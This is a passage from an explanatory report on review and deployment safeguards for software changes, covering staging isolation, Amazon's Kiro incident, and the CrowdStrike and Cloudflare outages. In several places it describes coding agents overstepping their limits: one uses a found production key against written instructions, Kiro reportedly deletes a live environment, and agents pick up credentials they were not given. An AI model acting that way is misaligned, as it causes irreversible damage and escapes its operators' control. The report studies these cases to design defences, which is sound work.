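The same is true of outside services. In June 2021, the streaming service HBO Max sent an empty message titled "Integration Test Email #1" to part of its mailing list. The email was harmless, but a test that issued refunds or cancelled bookings would have done harm. Agents make such accidents more likely because they may run a test hundreds of times while working on a bug. Many payment companies issue separate test keys that cannot move real money. A team can also set staging to deliver every email to an internal mailbox, regardless of the recipient's address.

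Artifacts are the only one of the six routes that normally passes through a deployment gate. In 2020, attackers who had broken into SolarWinds, which makes network management software, added hidden code to one of its products during the build. SolarWinds signed the result and distributed it as an ordinary update, and as many as 18,000 customers installed it. Engineers could not have found the hidden code by reviewing the source code because it wasn't there. A company can guard against this by building the same source on two separate systems and comparing the results.

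An agent can cause damage through this route without any attacker. In staging, it might write a scheduled job, a database script or a configuration file that does nothing until it reaches production, where it deletes "old" records that customers still need. Extra review hours help most on this route because a person may well review that file before release. On the other five routes, the damage can happen before anyone has a change to read.

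### What the standards require

Several security standards already require organizations to separate their environments. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's standard, requires access controls to enforce the separation between production and pre-production systems. It also bans real card numbers from pre-production systems unless the organization protects those systems as strictly as it protects live cardholder data. NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for US federal systems, includes a control for testing changes in a separate environment before they reach the operational one. ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, lists the separation of development, testing and production among its controls.

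An organization can comply with PCI DSS, NIST's guidance and ISO 27001 and still leave a route from staging to production. PCI DSS covers systems that handle card data or could affect its security, so if a rental company leaves its card payments to an outside processor, its reservation database might be outside the standard's scope. NIST's guidance calls for separation that keeps test activity from affecting operations, but the separation can be physical or logical, and the organization decides how strong a logical barrier must be. NIST includes this control in its baseline only for systems where a failure would have the most serious effects. ISO 27001 lets an organization leave out a control if it can justify the omission, and it does not specify how separate two environments must be.

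An auditor could miss a token in an unrelated file on an engineer's laptop and reasonably conclude that a company has separated its environments because it has two databases, two networks and two sets of user accounts. The standards also do not set a test for whether an agent can reach anything that gives it access to production, which is what mattered at PocketOS.

A team can run such a test itself. It can collect every key, token and login that the agent could read in its working environment, then use each one from there to make a harmless request to production, such as listing volume names. Production should refuse every request. If one succeeds, the agent has a route into production. The team can repeat the test every week, since new keys appear all the time. The test may miss a token that can delete volumes but not list them, so the team should also check the permissions recorded for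 each key.

The team can also leave a fake production token where an agent might find it and raise an alarm whenever anything tries to use it. No legitimate task requires the token, so almost every alarm deserves attention. The alarms do not close any route to production, but they give some evidence of how often agents pick up credentials they were not given, which is part of the leak probability q in the priority rule.

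### The cost of a staging system that differs from production

Separating staging from production makes the two differ more, so staging reveals fewer of the faults that will appear in production. A query may run instantly on a thousand invented customers and time out on three million real ones. Invented records also tend to be tidy, whereas a real database contains bookings that end before they start and customers with no surname.

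If one in twenty of the invented company's harmful staging changes would otherwise damage production, closing every route would avoid about $12,620 of expected loss a day. But if the isolated staging system missed more faults, the share of production changes that were harmful might rise, say from 2% to 3%. The company makes 50 production changes a day, its reviewers catch half of the harmful ones, and it loses $50,000 on each one they miss. The increase would therefore add $12,500 a day to the expected loss, cancelling almost all of the gain.

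A company usually doesn't have to choose between realistic staging and safe staging, because much of what makes staging realistic is different from what makes it dangerous. Staging needs the same software versions, network layout and settings as production, and a similar amount of data, but it rarely needs credentials for the live database. A company can build both environments from the same scripts and give each its own account and credentials, much as AWS does in its reference pipeline. Removing the domain token from PocketOS's files would not have made any staging test less realistic.

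Real data is the hardest thing to replace in a staging environment. Cooper, Railway's chief executive, told Latent Space's *Railway* that he wants customers to be able to clone an environment, including its production data and services, test their changes there, and merge them back without reproducing everything in staging. Testing on real data would reveal faults that invented data cannot, and a mistaken deletion in the clone would do little harm as long as the clone really is separate. But every clone would be another copy of customers' records that could leak, and a company with fifty agents, each working in its own clone, could have fifty such copies. If a clone inherited the live application's keys, it would also have access to the same payment and email accounts.

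Masking reduces that risk by replacing names, addresses and card numbers while keeping the structure of the data. But somebody has to decide whether to mask each new database column, and a person's pattern of bookings may still identify them. Masking can also remove the odd values that cause faults, such as an address with an unexpected character.

A company that needs both realism and isolation can run two staging environments. Agents would do most of their work in one with invented data, test modes for outside services and no route to production, so they would need little supervision. A smaller one would hold copied data for the few tests that need it, with the same access rules and level of review as production. PCI DSS allows real card numbers outside production on the same condition. The second environment costs money and has to be kept consistent with the first. It also means that some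 tests need human review again, but only those where a mistake could expose real people's data.

Some faults will appear only in production, however good the staging system is. A payment service may be slower with real cards than in its test mode, and no staging test reproduces everything customers do. A team with strict separation should therefore expect to find more faults after release, which makes a staged rollout more important.

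## Amazon: the reported senior sign-off after outages

In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, reportedly damaged a production system using access it already had through the engineer running it, whereas the agent at PocketOS had to find a key first. Three months later, after outages on Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times reported that senior engineers would have to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon disputes much of both stories and denies that it introduced such a rule.

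### The December disruption and the engineer's role

The Financial Times reported on the December event in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to GeekWire, they said AWS engineers had let Kiro make changes to a system, and the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which was followed by a 13-hour interruption. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening.

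Amazon confirmed that Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, was disrupted in one of its 39 regions. It called the event brief without giving its length, and said that no customers had inquired about it. Amazon attributed the disruption to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls. The user was an AWS employee, according to a company statement quoted in PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*. Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production environment, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*. The newspaper also reported a second disruption involving AI tools, which Amazon says happened outside AWS.

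In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. AWS told The Stack that the engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected". An agent that acts through such a role can do whatever the role allows. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the newspaper's sources said that the AI tools had the same permissions as human workers, but their output did not get the approval that a worker's would usually need.

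AWS told CRN that Kiro by default asks for authorization before any action, and that users choose which actions it can take (*AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*). Amazon has not made clear publicly whether the engineer had turned these requests off or had approved the deletion. Either way, the sources' account suggests that only the people running the agent had a chance to stop the deletion.

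User error and a bad decision by the agent are compatible explanations. The role made the deletion possible and, if the sources are right, the agent chose it. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon called AI's involvement a coincidence because any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. That is true of what the role allowed, but it is little evidence of how likely the deletion was. An engineer might hold an overly broad role for years and never consider deleting a live system to repair it.

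*Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) reports that Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, described agents that behave this way, fixating on one destructive path. An agent asked to upgrade a database, for example, might keep trying to delete and recreate it. Brandwine, speaking generally, said that explaining to an agent why an action would cause an outage works much better than forbidding it. But the agent at PocketOS acted against written instructions, so it is safer to add explanations to narrow permissions than to replace the permissions with them.

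Amazon says it added numerous safeguards after the December event but names only one, "mandatory peer review for production access". The Stack notes that the company did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. The phrase could mean that a colleague approves each new grant of access, each session or each command. Reviewing new grants would take little time, but it would not have helped if the engineer had already had access for years. Reviewing each command would have required a second person to approve the deletion, but it risks approval fatigue. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production.

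### The March outages and the disputed rule

On 2 March 2026, Amazon's shopping site showed wrong delivery times at checkout, and the company reportedly lost 120,000 orders as a result. On 5 March, a six-hour outage prevented customers from checking out, seeing prices or opening their accounts. Amazon lost 6.3 million orders because of that outage, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*. The site had four high-severity incidents in one week, as Roytburg (2026) recounts in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*.

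Amazon's retail technology leaders discussed the outages at their weekly meeting on 10 March. The Financial Times obtained a briefing note for the meeting and an email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge. Amazon disputes several points in the newspaper's account.

| Question | What the Financial Times reported | What Amazon said |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI contribute? | The note described a "trend of incidents" since the third quarter of 2025 and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one factor | Only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools |
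| Did AI write faulty code? | The note referred to AI-assisted changes | None of the incidents involved AI-written code |
| Did Amazon add a sign-off rule? | Junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes | It introduced no such requirement |
| Was the meeting unusual? | Attendance was mandatory, for a "deep dive" into the outages | It was a routine weekly review |

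According to Amazon, only one incident involved AI, and in that incident an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

The first two disagreements may be smaller than they look. The note covered a trend of several months, while Amazon's reply covered only the outages reviewed at the meeting. An engineer can also make an AI-assisted change without using any AI-written code, as the wiki incident shows. Roytburg reports that the reference to generative AI disappeared from the note before the meeting and that the newspaper saw both versions. Somebody may have removed it because it was embarrassing or wrong.

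The two accounts of the sign-off rule are harder to reconcile. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives both the newspaper's account of Treadwell's email and Amazon's denial that junior and mid-level engineers need senior approval. Treadwell may have proposed a rule that the company never adopted, or the newspaper may have misunderstood the email. Some later commentary, including Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, presents the rule as fact.

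Amazon also said that the cause of the wiki incident was "unrelated to AI", which is hard to accept when an AI tool supplied the bad advice. Its main point was that its systems had let one team's mistake have "broader impact than it should have". If so, the underlying fault was that a single mistake could do too much damage. A senior reviewer might make such a mistake less likely but would not limit the damage from one that got through.

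Reports based on internal documents also describe a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which directly affect shoppers through functions such as ordering and payment. Engineers had to get two reviews and document each change before deploying it, according to NDTV, which cites Business Insider. Canadian Occupational Safety adds that changes also had to pass automated reliability checks. Treadwell called the approach "controlled friction". As described, the requirements depended on which system was being changed, not on who wrote the change or with what tool. Amazon could therefore run the programme and still truthfully deny having added approval requirements for engineers who use AI.

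### Twenty changes a day

The reported sign-off rule is a useful example of dividing review by author and tool instead of by stakes, whether or not Amazon adopted it. Suppose four junior engineers each make five AI-assisted changes a day, and one senior engineer needs 20 minutes to review each change. The reviews take 400 minutes, leaving 80 minutes of an eight-hour day. Over a week, they take more than 33 hours, at least three times the median that Newman and colleagues found.

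If the senior engineer can spare only 100 minutes a day, five changes get a proper review and 15 join the queue. After two working weeks, 150 changes are waiting, which is six more weeks of reviews at that rate. The engineer could instead clear the queue every day by spending five minutes on each change.

Now suppose that two of the 20 changes touch a critical system. Requiring senior sign-off only for those two would take 40 minutes of the senior engineer's time. To compare the benefits, assume that each change has a 2% chance of being harmful, that a harmful change costs $50,000 in a critical system and $500 elsewhere, and that the senior engineer catches half of the harmful changes.

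| Rule | Changes reviewed | Senior minutes a day | Expected loss avoided a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior review of every AI-assisted change by a junior | 20 | 400 | $1,090 |
| Senior review of changes to critical systems | 2 | 40 | $1,000 |

The narrow rule achieves 92% of the broad rule's benefit in a tenth of the review time. The broad rule's extra 360 minutes of review avoid only $90 of loss but cost $540 at the $90 an hour the invented company pays its reviewers. If the heavier load lowered the share of harmful changes the senior engineer catches from 50% to 45%, the broad rule would avoid $981 of loss a day, less than the narrow one.

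The narrow rule would take more time if it also covered changes by senior engineers, or if it required two reviews, as Amazon's programme reportedly did. Two 20-minute reviews of each critical change would take 80 minutes in total, still a fifth of the time the broad rule would take. Amazon's teams already have a colleague review every change going to production, so the second review might be the only addition.

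### What author and tool can predict

An engineer's seniority and use of AI may help to predict whether a change is harmful, but they are of little use in predicting the size of the loss. In the example, the loss varies by a factor of 100, which no difference between junior and senior engineers could offset. Even if a minor change were certain to be harmful, reviewing it would avoid only $12.50 in losses a minute, half as much as reviewing a critical change with a 2% chance of harm.

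The two rules also select different changes.

| Change | Reported sign-off rule | Rule for critical systems |
|---|---|---|
| Junior uses AI to correct a help page | Senior review | Ordinary review |
| Junior rewrites payment code by hand | Ordinary review | Extra review |
| Senior uses an agent to rewrite payment code | Ordinary review | Extra review |
| Junior uses an agent to rewrite payment code | Senior review | Extra review |

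Seniority can mislead even as a guide to how likely a change is to cause an outage, because managers tend to give the most dangerous work to their most experienced people. A junior engineer's average change may be less likely to cause one because it is easier.

AI use is becoming a poor way to decide which changes need senior approval, too. Engadget reports that Amazon's leaders set a goal for 80% of developers to use AI tools every week. If nearly everyone uses AI for nearly everything, a rule for AI-assisted changes becomes a rule for all changes by junior engineers. AI assistance is also hard to verify. The engineer who followed the bad advice from the wiki might have typed every line by hand, and it isn't clear whether that change would have needed senior approval. If declaring AI assistance means waiting for approval, engineers under pressure to deliver have a reason not to declare it.

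Wharton combines the two approaches by recommending senior review of AI-assisted changes that affect revenue, compliance or customers' experience. Senior reviewers would not have to read changes to help pages, but a handwritten change to payment code would still be exempt. A team could instead review every change to systems that affect those three areas, and decide how closely to read each one based on the author's experience and the tools they used.

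Neither rule would necessarily have covered the December event. If the newspaper's sources are right, Kiro acted directly on a live system, so there may have been no proposed change for a senior engineer to read.

### For and against senior review

The best argument for senior review is that experienced engineers know things about a system that aren't in its code or documentation. One of them might have recognized that the wiki's advice was outdated. They may also remember which other services depend on a component, which would help them judge how much damage a change could do. Meta's trial of expert reviewers gives this argument some support, although it covered only the riskiest 5% of changes.

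TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-scanning tools. In the survey, 96% did not trust AI code to be functionally correct, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. These results support having a second person review the code, but do not show that the reviewer has to be senior.

Senior approval also makes a named, experienced person answerable for the result. But it can weaken the author's sense of responsibility, since a junior engineer may submit something they only half understand and trust the reviewer to catch problems. Brandwine prefers "accountability end to end", in which the person who deploys an agent remains responsible for what it does. Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the logs show which employee it acted for. These records help investigators find out who was responsible, but only after the damage, and they work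 best alongside the tight permissions and automated guardrails that Amazon also uses.

Brandwine's comments also count against the broad rule. He said that when people repeatedly approve agents' actions, "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". As Hembree notes, Amazon has a commercial reason to argue against human checkpoints, because it sells services for running agents at scale. But Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts supports his point. His objection applies more to a long series of quick approvals than to a few thorough reviews of critical changes.

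The other main drawback is that changes queue for review. DORA's surveys linked outside approval to slower delivery but not to fewer failures. A senior colleague on the same team knows the code better than a board does, but 20 changes a day would still cause delays. Review also takes senior engineers away from work that may prevent more outages. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* describes the reported rule as moving them from building to reviewing. A senior engineer who spends 400 minutes a day on review has little time to correct an outdated wiki, narrow an overly broad role or design a system in which one mistake does less damage.

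### Why nobody outside Amazon can tell what worked

Outsiders cannot evaluate the sign-off rule because they do not know whether any team followed it. The 90-day programme should have ended around June 2026, but neither Amazon nor the press appears to have reported its results. Amazon reviews incidents internally through a process called Correction of Error, and The Stack found that it publishes a full account of only about one a year. The lack of news about another deletion is therefore weak evidence that peer review for production access has prevented one.

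Even a fall in outages after March would be weak evidence that the programme worked, because it followed an exceptionally bad week. If Amazon's shopping site averaged one high-severity incident a week, occurring at random, it would still have a week with four or more about once a year. If managers introduced a new policy after each of those weeks, incidents would then fall by about three-quarters on average, even if the policy did nothing.

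Lost orders would be at least as hard to interpret, because the outage on 5 March reportedly led to more than 50 times as many lost orders as the one three days earlier. Any comparison would depend mainly on whether another outage of that size happened to occur. Amazon also updated its internal guidance after the wiki incident and reportedly introduced documentation, extra reviews and automated checks together, so any of these changes could have caused a real improvement.

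Counting completed reviews would show only whether engineers complied. In an October 2026 memo to Amazon's engineers, published by Terkowitz (2026) in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, senior engineers call measures such as code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" because they are disconnected from what matters. They recommend judging work by long-term outcomes, but acknowledge that these are slow to appear and hard to separate from other trends.

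Amazon could have learned more by starting the programme on a random half of the 335 systems and adding the rest 90 days later. It could then have compared outages and reversals per change between the two halves, and recorded the faults that only the second reviewer found. The comparison would also need to include the weeks after the extra reviews ended, because engineers might have delayed their riskiest changes until then to avoid the reviews.

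## CrowdStrike and Cloudflare: changes that skipped staged rollout

A senior engineer who signs off a change is predicting how it will behave in production. In a staged rollout, a team tests that prediction by releasing the change to a few real machines or users before everyone else. This divides production into levels of exposure, so a fault does little damage at first and the team can use measurements to catch some of the problems that reviewers would otherwise have to find.

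CrowdStrike, a security company, and Cloudflare both released their program code in stages, but in 2024 and 2025 they had large outages after sending other kinds of change to all their machines at once. AI agents did not cause these outages, but they show what can happen when a company exempts a class of change from its normal gates.

### From the first group to everyone

Cloudflare releases software several times a day. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the team that owns a service must first define which metrics show that a release has succeeded or failed, how the release should spread, and what to do if it fails. The new version first handles traffic from Cloudflare's own employees, then goes to growing percentages of customers, starting with those on the free plan.

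At each step, the system waits and monitors the measurements before continuing. Some services need longer waits than others, and some teams accept false alarms so they can set a stricter limit on errors. If a step fails, the system restores the old version and can page an engineer. Engineers often call the first group to receive a new version a canary.

In the rule for dividing review hours, a staged rollout reduces L, the loss from a harmful change. The invented company makes 50 production changes a day, of which one on average is harmful and costs $50,000. Suppose it first sends each change to 1% of customers and catches four out of five harmful changes before they spread. Those four cost about $500 each and the fifth still costs $50,000, so the average loss falls to $10,400. Having a person read every change, without a staged rollout, left an average loss of $25,000.

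Production review is still worthwhile with the trial in place. If reviewers are equally good at noticing the faults the trial reveals and those it misses, the trial reduces the value of a minute of production review from $16.67 to $3.47. That is still more than the $0.75 that a minute of staging review is worth.

### How many requests a trial needs

If a fault affects 1 request in 10,000 and the first group sends 50,000 requests to the new version, the team should expect about five failures. The chance of seeing none is (1 − 0.0001)⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, but it is much higher for rarer faults.

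| Requests affected by the fault | Expected failures in 50,000 requests | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | Almost zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 95% |

If 50,000 requests succeed without a failure, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that the fault affects fewer than about 1 request in 17,000. At that rate, a service that handles 100 million requests a day could still have almost 6,000 daily failures. If a fault depends on a customer's settings, 50,000 requests from 20 customers may be little better than a sample of 20.

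Real services always have some failures, which makes a new fault harder to notice. If 1 request in 1,000 normally fails, the team should expect 50 failures in its trial of 50,000 requests, and that number will often vary by seven or more in either direction. A fault that adds five failures would not stand out. The trial would need about 900,000 requests for the extra failures from the same fault to reach three standard deviations of the normal variation. The team can reduce that number by counting only new kinds of error, since even one crash with an unfamiliar message deserves attention.

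For the service with 100 million requests a day, a 1% trial collects 50,000 requests in 72 minutes and 900,000 in just under 22 hours. A small company with 5,000 requests a day would need ten days to collect 50,000, even if it sent every request to the new version, so it has to rely more on tests and on people reading the code.

### Faults that a first group misses

Some faults appear only under a rare combination of conditions. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft 365's email and other services failed because of a defect in a July update to the servers that route their traffic. The update had passed its load tests and run worldwide for more than three months, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026). The tests had focused on machines with fewer processor cores, where the defect was less severe.

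According to Microsoft (2026), three conditions together exposed the defect: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the servers that handle email, and North American use was at its peak. As servers failed, their traffic moved to the remaining ones, until more than 80% were unresponsive. Microsoft's usual methods of reversing a release could not quickly remove such an old change, so engineers had to write a new update. A load test on the newer machines might have revealed the fault, but no practical waiting period would have been long enough to do so.

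A staged rollout can also miss slow data corruption. Suppose a change to a shop's invoicing code leaves one cent of tax off each invoice. Every request succeeds at its normal speed, so the rollout continues, and an accountant finds the error at the end of the month. Restoring the old code does not correct the invoices already in the database. To catch the error sooner, the team would have needed to check the data itself, for example by comparing tax with sales each day.

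A rollback cannot undo some actions either, such as the deletion at PocketOS. If a change mistakenly tells customers that their bookings are cancelled, a 1% trial at a company with a million customers could still send that message to 10,000 people. Reviewers can add most to a staged rollout by looking for faults with irreversible effects before the first group receives the change.

### CrowdStrike: a content file with one field too many

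CrowdStrike's Falcon software looks for signs of attack on customers' computers. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways updates reached customers. In the first, program code went through automated and manual tests, then to CrowdStrike's own machines, early adopters and finally everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind.

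Content files went through a less strict release process. These files list the patterns of behaviour the program looks for, and CrowdStrike has to update them quickly as attackers change their methods. The Content Validator checked each file before CrowdStrike published it, but CrowdStrike did not stage the rollout and customers could not delay the update. CrowdStrike emphasized that a content file is configuration data, not code.

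A data file could still crash a computer if the program reading it mishandled the data. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a new type of content had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier files did not cause crashes because their 21st field held a wildcard, which matches anything, so the program never needed the missing value. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a file that required a specific value in that field. The program tried to read a 21st value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

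CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. The withdrawal protected computers that had not yet received the file but did not restart the ones that had crashed. Ten days after the release, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were online.

CrowdStrike had treated content files as low-risk, and it gave three reasons for trusting this one: a stress test in March, the Content Validator's checks and the success of earlier files of the same type. But the validator also assumed that the program would supply 21 values, and the test and the earlier files had used the wildcard, so they provided no evidence about the 21st field. Only four such entries had gone into production before July. Even if they had been a random sample, four successes would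 rule out only failure rates above about 53%.

A human reviewer might easily have missed the fault too, because the new entry matched the definition of its type. To notice the problem, the reviewer would have had to compare that definition with the program's code. But a trial on even a thousand customers' computers would almost certainly have revealed the fault, because an affected computer crashed the next time Windows notified the program of a message between processes.

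CrowdStrike has since added a check on the number of values, and tests that put a specific value in each field. It also introduced staged rollout for content updates, with a waiting period after each group, and gave customers more control over when they receive them.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025: a gradual change with an instant effect

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a bot. The model needs a file listing the traits, or features, it should consider. Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to its entire network to respond quickly to new kinds of bot.

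On 18 November, Cloudflare changed the permissions on the database that produced the file. Prince (2025) explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that a query then began to return duplicate entries because it did not specify which part of the database to search. The duplicates increased the number of features in the file from about 60 to more than 200, the most that the software on Cloudflare's machines could accept. Where the software ran into this limit, it failed and visitors saw error pages.

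Cloudflare was making the permissions change gradually, but that did not limit the damage. Only the updated part of the database produced bad files, but each one went to every machine on the network. The gradual change also made the problem harder to diagnose, because the network recovered whenever a good file arrived and failed again after a bad one. Engineers at first suspected an attack.

The main outage lasted about three hours, from 11:28 to 14:30 by Prince's timeline, although Cloudflare later described it as two hours and ten minutes. Cloudflare had treated data files generated by its own systems as low-risk because it wrongly assumed they would always be valid. It decided to check these files as strictly as it checks data from customers.

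Someone who reviewed only the permissions change would have had little reason to consider its effect on bot detection. A team should therefore ask what a change affects and whether those effects also spread in stages.

### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025: turning off a test tool

Seventeen days later, Cloudflare was protecting customers from a serious vulnerability in React, a widely used tool for building websites. It needed to inspect more of each incoming request, so it began raising the memory limit for this inspection from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte. It released this change gradually despite the urgency.

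An internal testing tool did not support the larger limit. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers did not need the tool at the time and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they turned it off through a system that updates every server within seconds. Turning it off triggered an error in an older version of Cloudflare's software. The affected customers' sites, which accounted for about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare serves, failed for about 25 minutes.

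Here the low-risk change was switching off something customers did not use. The engineers used a "killswitch", a control for quickly disabling a faulty rule. They followed a standard procedure that had worked in earlier incidents, but nobody had applied it to this type of rule before. Because of a bug that had been there for years, the code that ran afterwards relied on a result that no longer existed.

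After the November outage, Cloudflare had decided to stage such changes, but it had not finished the work. It believes the new system would have helped. The affected sites returned errors for almost every request, so even a small trial could have detected the problem if it included customers who used both the older software and the relevant set of security rules. Customers on the newer software would have had no errors.

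### Cloudflare's "Fail Small" plan

Cloudflare announced "Code Orange: Fail Small" later that month and gave it priority over all other work. The main task was to release configuration changes in stages, as it did with software. By May 2026, Cloudflare reported that it had finished, having missed its original target of the end of March. Its new system, Snapstone, packages a configuration change and releases it gradually, with monitoring and automatic reversal. Teams can use it for a data file, like the one released in November, or for a single setting, like the one changed in December.

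Cloudflare's software also now keeps the last working configuration if it cannot read a new one. If it has no working configuration to keep, each product either lets traffic through with reduced function or blocks it, depending on which would do less harm. Some services now run as separate copies for different groups of customers. In one week, Cloudflare started more than 50 deployments of the service that runs customers' own programs, each beginning with customers on free plans.

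Starting with free customers makes a failure in the first step less serious, but it shifts risk onto them. It may also miss faults in features that only paying customers use, so a later step has to test those features on a small group.

During both outages, Cloudflare's own security controls kept some staff from the tools they needed for repairs. The company has since created backup access to 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practised using it in April 2026. Automatic reversal needs similar protection, because it will not work if it depends on the system that has just failed.

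Cloudflare now uses AI to check code against a set of engineering rules and requires extra human review where the AI finds a possible violation. This directs reviewers to particular changes, much as Meta's risk score does. Cloudflare claims that, had the rules existed earlier, the faults behind both outages would have been rejected before they entered the code. That is plausible, but Cloudflare wrote some of the rules in response to those faults, so this doesn't show how well they will catch other faults. Cloudflare also predicts that a repeat of the November change would affect only a small percentage of traffic. It could test this by releasing a harmless but invalid file and checking where the rollout stops.

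### Error budgets

A team can also adjust its gates according to recent failures. Google's site reliability engineers developed a method for this called an error budget. If a team promises that its service will work 99.9% of the time over 30 days, its error budget is the other 0.1%, or 43.2 minutes of failure. The team releases changes as usual while some of the budget remains. Once the budget is used up, the team pauses ordinary releases or requires more testing and review until reliability recovers.

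The invented company makes 1,500 production changes in 30 days. About 30 are harmful and reviewers catch half, so the other 15 can each use an average of 2.9 minutes of the budget. If agents tripled the number of changes and nothing else improved, 45 harmful changes would get through, and each could use less than one minute. A staged rollout could keep failures within that limit. If the company weights each failure by the share of traffic it affects, a fault that breaks 1% of traffic for ten minutes uses 0.1 minutes.

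An error budget doesn't require anyone to estimate the risk of each change, and it lets managers agree on a rule for slowing down before a dispute arises. But it responds only after something has gone wrong. CrowdStrike's content files could have had a perfect record on 18 July 2024, the day before a new one caused the outage. An error budget also counts only the failures that the team measures, so the missing tax in the earlier example would use none of it.

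If Cloudflare had applied a 99.9% target to its whole network, the November outage would have used more than four months of error budget, and ordinary releases would still have been paused on 5 December. The pause might not have prevented that day's outage, because teams usually exempt urgent security work. After the December outage, Cloudflare stopped all changes to its network until it had better ways to limit and reverse them.

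Pausing every release lets changes pile up into the large batches that DORA warns about. A team that has overspent its budget could instead keep releasing small changes but use a smaller first group and wait longer between steps.

### Urgent patches

Security patches, however, create pressure to release quickly, because most machines remain exposed to attack during testing. Cloudflare's December outage began with such a patch, and the pressure has grown as AI finds more vulnerabilities. Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). The NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity agency, has also told organizations to prepare for a wave of patches, in *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*.

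That November, outages affected Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US air traffic system and the National Security Agency, among others. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reported that the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions. The government and several of the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked. Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI or agents.

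The evidence that hurried patching caused these outages is strongest for the NSA. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had not come back up as expected after patching. For most of the others, security experts have inferred the link. Yuval Itzchakov, whose company sells security testing, told Reuters in a report carried by The Straits Times that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours and without full testing.

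Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, recalls that when he was Chicago's chief information officer, he let patches "bake in" while other organizations discovered their faults. He argues that organizations can no longer wait like this. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports data from the security company Rapid7 that support him, at least for vulnerabilities that attackers use. But most vulnerabilities are not known to have been exploited. The Straits Times reports 1,363 known cases among about 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, or 1.4%. A team can therefore release most patches at its normal pace and save the faster route for patches that fix vulnerabilities attackers are using or could easily use on its systems.

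Even then, a short trial may be better than none. Suppose a patch to a core system has a 2% chance of causing a $1 million outage, and a one-hour trial on 1% of machines would reveal four out of five such faults. The trial avoids about $15,800 of expected loss. If the unpatched system has a 5% chance each day of a breach costing $5 million, the hour's delay adds about $10,400 of expected loss, so the trial is worthwhile. A full day's delay would add $250,000, so a trial that long would not be worthwhile.

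These figures are invented, and even an hour's wait would be too long if an attack were more likely. In that case, a team may be able to take the vulnerable system offline or block the attack by other means while it tests the patch. ITIL's emergency change process similarly shortens approval, but a team in a hurry should also check the small supporting changes. In December, Cloudflare rolled out an urgent fix in stages, but switching off a test tool during the rollout caused an outage.

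### When agents release changes

Goldstein recommends that a person who understands the system approve what goes into production. At Cloudflare, people who understood the system had judged it safe to turn off the test tool, and a second person who shared their assumption would probably have approved the change. Reviewers might be more useful deciding which kinds of change may skip the staged rollout, since one such decision can affect thousands of releases.

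This matters more if agents release changes. An agent that can use both a staged route and an instant one may choose the instant route because it finishes the task sooner. A written instruction is a weak safeguard, as the PocketOS case showed, so the team should withhold the instant route's credentials from the agent. The delivery system should stage everything else the agent can change, including settings, permissions and generated files. On-call engineers can keep the instant route for emergencies, which should be rare enough for a second person to check each use.

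Teams may want to let agents reverse faulty releases, because reversing them quickly limits the damage. Restoring a version that recently worked is usually safe, but disabling one component can put the system into a state that nobody has tested, as happened at Cloudflare in December. Agents should therefore have access only to reversals that the team has rehearsed. They also should not be able to alter the health measurements for their own releases.

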